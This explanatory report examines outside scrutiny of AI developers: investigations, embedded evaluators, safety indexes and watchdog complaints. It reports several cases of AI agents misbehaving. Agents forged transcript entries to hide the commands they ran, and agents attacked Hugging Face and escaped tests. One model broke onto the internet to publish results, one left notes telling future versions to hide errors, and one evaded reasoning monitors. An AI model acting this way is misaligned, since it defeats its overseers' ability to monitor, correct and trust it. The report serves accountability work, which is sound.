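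The extra visits corrected some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent, one of the main organisers of the agents' work. A report based only on the first two days could have described the agents' organisation quite differently.

Three people could not read this much material in six days, since many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand but had to trust the agents for much of the rest. They found that their agents made mistakes, missed important findings and often adopted the point of view of the agents being studied.

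GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. Without AI help, they could not have investigated an incident of this size in the time they had.

Some of the records were also unreliable, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The investigators found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said this model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

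The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigators to seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had and how they behaved. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach had spread or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Nor did they study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Although the investigation revealed a lot about the agents, it therefore revealed little about OpenAI's responsibility for the attack.

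OpenAI could redact any confidential information beyond the basic terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report included over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their judgements, but they stood by their findings.

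According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a fuller investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. In November 2026 Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, questioned how complete the investigation was, citing the short visits and the reliance on AI agents. Wijk and colleagues had already disclosed both limitations.

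### Tests by a competitor

A company can also invite a rival to test its models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude models did. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions but made more mistakes.

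A competitor has the expertise to design difficult tests and does not need to be paid. It also has a commercial reason to look for faults, which should make it less likely to approve a false claim. But it may design tests that suit its own models, and two companies that test each other at the same time might both hold back to avoid retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which organised the inspections and decided the ratings when nuclear power companies inspected one another's plants.

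In the exchange, each company's researchers could test the other company's models, but they did not get the kinds of training records, internal documents and interviews that METR used in its review of Opus 4. When they found bad behaviour, they could not check the other company's explanation for it.

### What the company still controls

In all these cases, the company could decide whether to take part and on what terms. Anthropic chose METR to review its reports, and OpenAI set the dates the Hugging Face investigation would cover. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review itself, but thezvi noted that it did not do so for the August 2026 risk report.

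The best defence of invited reviews is that they revealed problems no uninvited critic could have found. Nothing in Anthropic's published summary of its survey indicated that one of the five employees had never answered the question, and an outsider could not have known that Anthropic had doubts about its own sabotage test. METR published both facts, along with a finding that a major part of a risk report did not support its conclusion. A reviewer who cared only about pleasing Anthropic would probably not have published these things.

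METR takes no fee, which may have made such criticism easier, but it still depends on companies for access. METR says this dependence affected what it left out of the Frontier Risk Report more than what it concluded. The published criticism therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but a problem may exist even if METR did not mention it. Companies may also be less willing to invite reviewers whom they expect to reject their main claim.

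METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusions is weaker evidence than its criticism, partly because many people already believed those conclusions. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post by an outside reader, called the 2025 conclusion unsurprising but the report important as a precedent. If an outsider thinks a claim is 95% likely to be true, approval from a reviewer who passes every true claim and half of the false ones raises that to only about 97%. A review could provide much more evidence when informed people disagree about whether a model is safe, but the company would then also have more to lose by inviting one.

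## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

METR began its official reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 too late to watch Anthropic train the models or see how the company's staff used them before release. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By December, Anthropic had brought in METR and the consulting company Accenture, and OpenAI had announced agreements with four evaluators, though the terms of these arrangements differed widely.

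### Why evaluators wanted to start earlier

AI companies used to bring in outside testers mainly at the end of a model's development. OpenAI, for example, has let them test early versions of its models before public release since GPT-4, but not before its own staff began using the models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes what can go wrong while a model is in use only inside the company. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, it covers an unreleased OpenAI model that was instructed to keep its test results private. The model hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

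Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. Developers also use their models to write code for later models and to monitor them. A model could secretly alter the results of an experiment, and someone who tested only the finished product would have no reason to check the experiment for tampering.

During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to OpenAI findings described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who questioned the finished model might never see the notes.

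Evaluators also need training records to interpret good results. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the example of tests of whether a model resists shutdown. Only someone with deep access can find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on them. If the developer did, a good score is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers, including some at Apollo Research, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier and the tests still went ahead. OpenAI could have ignored an outsider's warning too, although it would have had more to fear from an outsider who was free to publish.

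Working inside the company also does not make evaluators' tests more reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results apply outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thought evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex.

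### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wanted every developer of the most advanced models to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess how its models behaved. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord with a weaker promise, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

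The phrase "employee-like" is imprecise because a company's employees do not all have the same access. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. METR suggested more precisely in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions.

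### The open letter and AEF-1

Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluation, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No leading AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
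2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to go straight to the company's board. Companies should have limited time to request redactions, and should request them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
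4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Companies could make exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

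The signatories cited AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation, as one way to turn such demands into fixed terms. METR used AEF-1 for the Frontier Risk Report. A common standard lets readers compare evaluations because each evaluator has to describe its access and restrictions under the same headings.

The first condition rules out a fee that depends on the findings but allows a flat fee from the company under evaluation. An evaluator on a flat fee can still lose the next contract by being too critical, as the auditors of the Gujarat plants could. The fourth condition, secure funding, partly addresses this problem.

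The letter's signatories include the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models, and a member of METR's policy staff. Both organisations would benefit if companies admitted more evaluators on better terms. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, and that interest does not make the conditions unreasonable.

### The agreements compared

METR and Redwood Research had tried a form of embedding at OpenAI before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had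 redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's two arrangements. Its sources are Anthropic's announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and accounts of the other agreements, including Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). A dash marks a term that these sources leave unclear.

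| Evaluator | Duration | Material it sees | Its staff and the employees it can question | Payment | Redaction, publication and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | No end date; investment planned over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Can speak directly to employees | Anthropic pays | Can report incidents; no settled rules for reporting |
| METR at Anthropic | Since October 2026 | Close to what an employee sees | Six researchers, who have office space | None; METR uses its own funds | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but cannot block publication |
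| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Relevant code, training data and records; intermediate versions of agreed models | Six researchers, who can question employees OpenAI authorises | — | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | None; METR refuses money from AI companies | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
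| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and the researchers they can question | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models; appeal to OpenAI's executives and safety committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Models' internals during training | — | — | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some |

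METR got near-employee access at one company, but at OpenAI it got access to only a single training run. Its staff had the same skills in both places, so the difference probably reflects what each company was willing to allow. METR will look for misbehaviour in the run, which is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

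Apollo will examine "subversion", in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims to test: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are specific enough for Apollo to show that one is false. But OpenAI has limited the work to agreed models, periods and questions, so Apollo could confirm a claim for the agreed period without learning whether it was true the month before.

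Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs after training to find problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

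The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. If it found that the internal model deceived users in 20% of tests and a released model did so in 2%, the public report could include only the lower figure, even though the risks of internal models were a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on the findings, will receive them in full.

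Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then, if that is not enough, directly to the committee. How useful this is depends on how the committee responds. METR had no comparable appeal in 2025.

### How an employee's remark could reach the public

Apollo has unusually detailed terms for publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that her team switched off the monitors on some internal agents for a week in August. This is relevant to the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because OpenAI might have missed an attempt that week.

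If OpenAI has not authorised the engineer to talk to Apollo, the researcher must involve the company before the two have a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If OpenAI has authorised her, Apollo can listen to her but cannot publish the information on her word alone. It could look for independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records, and report any gap it found, subject to redactions. But the week might fall outside the agreed period, or OpenAI might withhold the records on security grounds.

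Apollo's other option is to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the information. If OpenAI refuses, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let Apollo disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo might write that OpenAI declined to attest to information about its monitoring, and that Apollo is therefore less confident that nobody missed an attempt at subversion, but it could not report what the engineer said.

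A reader can learn something from the refusal, but how much depends on why OpenAI refuses. Suppose the reader is initially 70% confident that the monitors ran throughout, and that Apollo would have asked for an attestation either way. Suppose also that OpenAI always refuses if the monitors were off and refuses 20% of the time if they were on, perhaps because the answer would reveal confidential details. After a refusal, the reader's confidence should fall to 32%. If OpenAI instead refuses half the time when the monitors were on, it should fall only to 54%. Readers therefore learn less from each refusal when a company often cites confidentiality.

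The rule does protect against mistakes. The engineer might have misunderstood what her team did or repeated an office rumour, and OpenAI could correct her. But the company can also be wrong. Anthropic told METR that five employees had changed their survey answers, when one of them had never directly answered. An evaluator who can publish only what the company confirms would struggle to correct such an error.

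Apollo's terms on redactions are better. OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may have to take some conclusions on trust.

### Who pays the evaluators

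Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. For now, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, but how much of Anthropic's $1 billion will go to Accenture is not public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports Anthropic's view that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would be closer to the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat.

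Accenture also has a separate partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This relationship appears to break the first condition of the open letter, which the signatories published on the same day that Anthropic announced the evaluation deal. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious problem with Claude, they could damage a business that their own company helps to run.

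Accenture has some reasons to be honest. It serves many other businesses and governments, so it may have more reputation to lose from a false report than a small evaluator would, though its clients may have little chance of finding out if it is lenient. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators.

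Goodfire has a conflict because it will use its tools to monitor OpenAI's training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and help make the models safer, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps correct a model will find it hard to judge the result as an outsider would. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay separate.

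METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and depends on donors instead. Critics have still questioned its independence, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who holds shares in an AI company could gain from a favourable review even if the company did not pay for it, so evaluators should disclose their donors' interests as well as their own. Such ties do not show that METR has been lenient, and its published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it has not.

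Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. This policy deals with personal shareholdings, but all these organisations also depend on companies for access to internal records, which they could not buy.

The pilots give evaluators a reason to be lenient. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may be finishing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company for better access. Signing a contract for both stages before the pilot began would have reduced this pressure.

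### The October dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that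 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI first said on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators and warning that the firings had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement carried by Financial Express. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

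Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received it. Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee assigned to help an investigator might share more than the company intended, especially if nobody has written down the limits. CNA mentions AI companies' fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

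Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who reads Korbak's account might decide it is safest to answer evaluators' questions briefly. A written list of permitted subjects would make it easier for employees to speak without risking their jobs. The November terms for Apollo provide some of that clarity, since employees can find out whether OpenAI has authorised them to talk, but the terms also make it easier for the company to decide what Apollo hears.

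### Objections to the OpenAI pilots

Critics saw the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

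Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had helped decide much of what the assessors would investigate and had given each of them different terms. Different terms can be sensible, because someone who studies a model's internals needs different material from someone who reviews test results. But they make it harder for readers to tell whether an evaluator missed a problem or never had access to the evidence.

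Mowshowitz was more positive, since he thought the work was valuable, the evaluators were credible, and OpenAI had allowed it voluntarily. But he agreed that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had linked the pilots to the White House accord without mentioning the September pledge, and he took this as a sign that it was retreating to the accord's weaker promise.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors and share what it learns, and added that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

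The point about standards is partly fair. Anthropic had said much the same in September, and a company admitting outsiders for the first time may want to start with a short pilot, which can expose practical problems before anyone depends on the results. But AEF-1 already existed, and the open letter had set out more demanding conditions two months before OpenAI announced its terms. The lack of an agreed standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, particularly as Anthropic had in October given METR's researchers nearly the same access as employees.

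OpenAI's pilots will not produce full results until 2027. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January, and Apollo's four-month pilot would last until at least mid-March even if it had started on the day of the announcement. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, and would need to see OpenAI's decisions as well as its models to do so.

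## Critics who work without the company's permission

Until OpenAI's outside assessors report in 2027, anyone who wants a second opinion on the company's newest models has to rely largely on people who have no agreement with it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed line by line the system card that OpenAI released for two new models in November 2026. He praised OpenAI for admitting that one model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reported in the card that, in some tests, this model evaded monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz inferred that such monitoring would soon have little value where it mattered most, a stronger conclusion than the reported tests can support.

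Close reading of this kind is one of several methods uninvited critics use. Other critics grade companies against a common list of criteria, track whether companies keep their promises, report from leaked documents and the accounts of former staff, or run their own tests on the models.

### A close reading of one finding

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it assessed whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this the CB-2 threshold and concluded that the model fell short of it. The company already assumed that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

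In September 2026 a group of outside reviewers checked Anthropic's conclusion using only published evidence. They agreed that the model probably fell short, but thought the same methods would be too shallow for more powerful models. The company had relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and judged its ideas and advice. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons.

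They also questioned an automated test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic compared the model with people who could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of computing tools, a graphics processor and up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources. If a larger token allowance would have raised the model's score, Anthropic had underestimated its ability. Wages and token prices alone would give a ratio of six to 15, so the reviewers presumably also counted the other equipment. Their estimate is rough, because money is an imperfect way to compare a scientist's effort with a model's.

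The critics' most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of this finding, although it had let other organisations examine a near-final version of the model for risks such as autonomy. They wanted an assessor to see all the unpublished data and report a conclusion.

The Mythos reviewers could count Anthropic's experts but could not read what the experts had written. They therefore could not have found a mistake like the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, which METR learned of from the company itself. Their agreement with Anthropic depends on the company having summarised its experts accurately. They reported no reply from Anthropic, and there is no evidence that the company changed the finding or its tests because of their review.

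### The AI Safety Index

Comparing companies would require many such reviews, written to the same standard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to provide a comparison twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for AI that could exceed human abilities, governance, and information sharing.

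The institute's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades within each area and across the six areas.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
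| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Letter grades make some small differences look important. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but this time it scored 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the American scale the institute uses. If five experts had graded a particular area and one of them had raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by about 0.03, enough to keep the C+. The institute does not disclose individual experts' grades, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

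All five companies that answered the survey finished above the four that did not. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company directly because it gives the experts more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect missing evidence rather than worse safety practices.

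Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, came last. It told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from training a model to ignore its safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a full safety framework.

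The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful, but its surveys have still produced some useful admissions. In answers the institute published in 2025, xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its model. OpenAI said it had the final say over what its system cards include from outside testers' reports. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, ticked the box for having commissioned outside tests, but explained that it "intended" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name.

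The grades' effect on what companies do is difficult to show. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that several companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, so Meta had a reason to do the work whatever its grade. Over the same period, the top four companies all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, a finding that Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode.

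### Holding companies to their promises

Some critics focus on whether companies have done what they said they would do. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed how well leading developers were working to prevent catastrophes, and a second site about their safety claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, both sites were last updated in September 2025. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for its 2026 grades, but its staff had to add the later papers. Because companies often revise their frameworks, an outdated tracker may leave readers unable to tell which promises were in force at a given time.

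In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by breaking its own safety promises. The law lets large AI developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow those frameworks. The allegation came a few days after OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

The argument was about a passage in OpenAI's framework that required special safeguards for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, but The Midas Project found no sign that the company had put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording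 was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the positions of both OpenAI and the Midas Project. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. Outsiders could assess the wording but not OpenAI's internal judgement about autonomy.

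The second, simpler allegation concerned another OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. It calls for each new model to be given a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project looked for these levels in the system cards of three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, and found none. Forlini (2026) first reported the story that September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

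OpenAI again denied violating the law, saying that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. That answers part of the complaint, since OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber abilities under the older framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* notes that Astra's card describes live monitoring for misbehaviour but does not give a risk level, so readers cannot tell whether the monitoring is what the framework requires. OpenAI may have assigned a level without publishing it, or may never have assigned one.

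The accounts cited here of two later events give no reason to think that the Midas Project's complaints caused them. In August OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the document at issue in February. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to that attack and to Astra's abilities. In November, two months after the second complaint, California sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the case concerns unsafe testing and misleading statements, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

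### Reporters, documents and former staff

Journalists have had clearer results. Vox's 2024 report on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements is the best example, because the company publicly acknowledged the problem and changed the terms Vox had described. That year Microsoft also had to correct its denial of the New York Times' report on the Bing test in India.

Both stories concerned facts that someone inside the company knew and that could be checked against a document or record. A journalist who obtains a contract can report on it without judging how dangerous a model is. The New York Times also relied on messages its reporters had seen when it later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed a warning about poor monitoring. By then OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of the attack on Hugging Face, so we cannot credit the article with those changes.

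Former employees sometimes go to the authorities as well as to reporters. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, a group of them joined independent experts in an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general let it proceed on conditions, including a stronger safety committee. The letter may have helped secure these conditions, but both already had a duty to review the plan.

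Reporters depend on what their sources choose to show them. A former employee may have a grievance or may know only part of the reasoning behind a decision, and the company may be unable to reply fully without revealing confidential information. Reporters can reduce this problem by finding a second source, but few people may have been present when the decision was made.

### False alarms and misplaced trust

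Critics without inside access to a company sometimes have to infer what happened from a few public facts. After the attack on Hugging Face, several AI safety experts argued that the models involved might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). In September OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to trigger its toughest safeguards, and that Astra had played no part in the attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*). If OpenAI is right, the experts raised a false alarm. But OpenAI was judging its own compliance, and the experts could not test the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking.

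The AFP article on the AI Safety Index mistakenly swapped two Chinese companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Fortune changed the headline of its February article on the Midas Project to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher up, but did not withdraw the story. These corrections concern how journalists presented a criticism and do not settle whether the criticism was right.

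Misplaced trust is harder to notice because nobody complains about it. In the July 2026 Index, OpenAI ranked first of nine companies in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. Within days, its agents had escaped from one of those tests. The Index's experts could not have known that employees had already warned executives about poor monitoring. They did advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used models widely, so the published evidence had not completely misled them.

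California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company admitted to state officials more than 80 cases of agents slipping out of its control in tests, IBTimes UK reports. Outsiders could not have worked out that number from system cards. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims. An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

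Outsiders occasionally know something before the company does. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and realised it only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's records, but it could see the damage to its own servers.

### Testing a model against the company's rules

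Some critics test the models themselves. To find out whether a chatbot's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to get around them, which the company's terms of service may forbid. The company could close the researcher's account partway through the study or threaten to sue. A cautious researcher might therefore avoid the tests most likely to reveal a serious flaw.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a safe harbour that would give legal and technical protection to researchers who test AI systems in good faith. That October, researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a workshop where many speakers agreed that outside evaluators needed more such protection, according to Freedom to Tinker. Rumman Chowdhury, who then led Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

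A company has reason for caution, because a criminal trying to get past its safeguards may behave just like a researcher. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as reporting the flaw privately before publishing it. If the company alone decides who has met them, it could still punish a researcher whose findings it dislikes.

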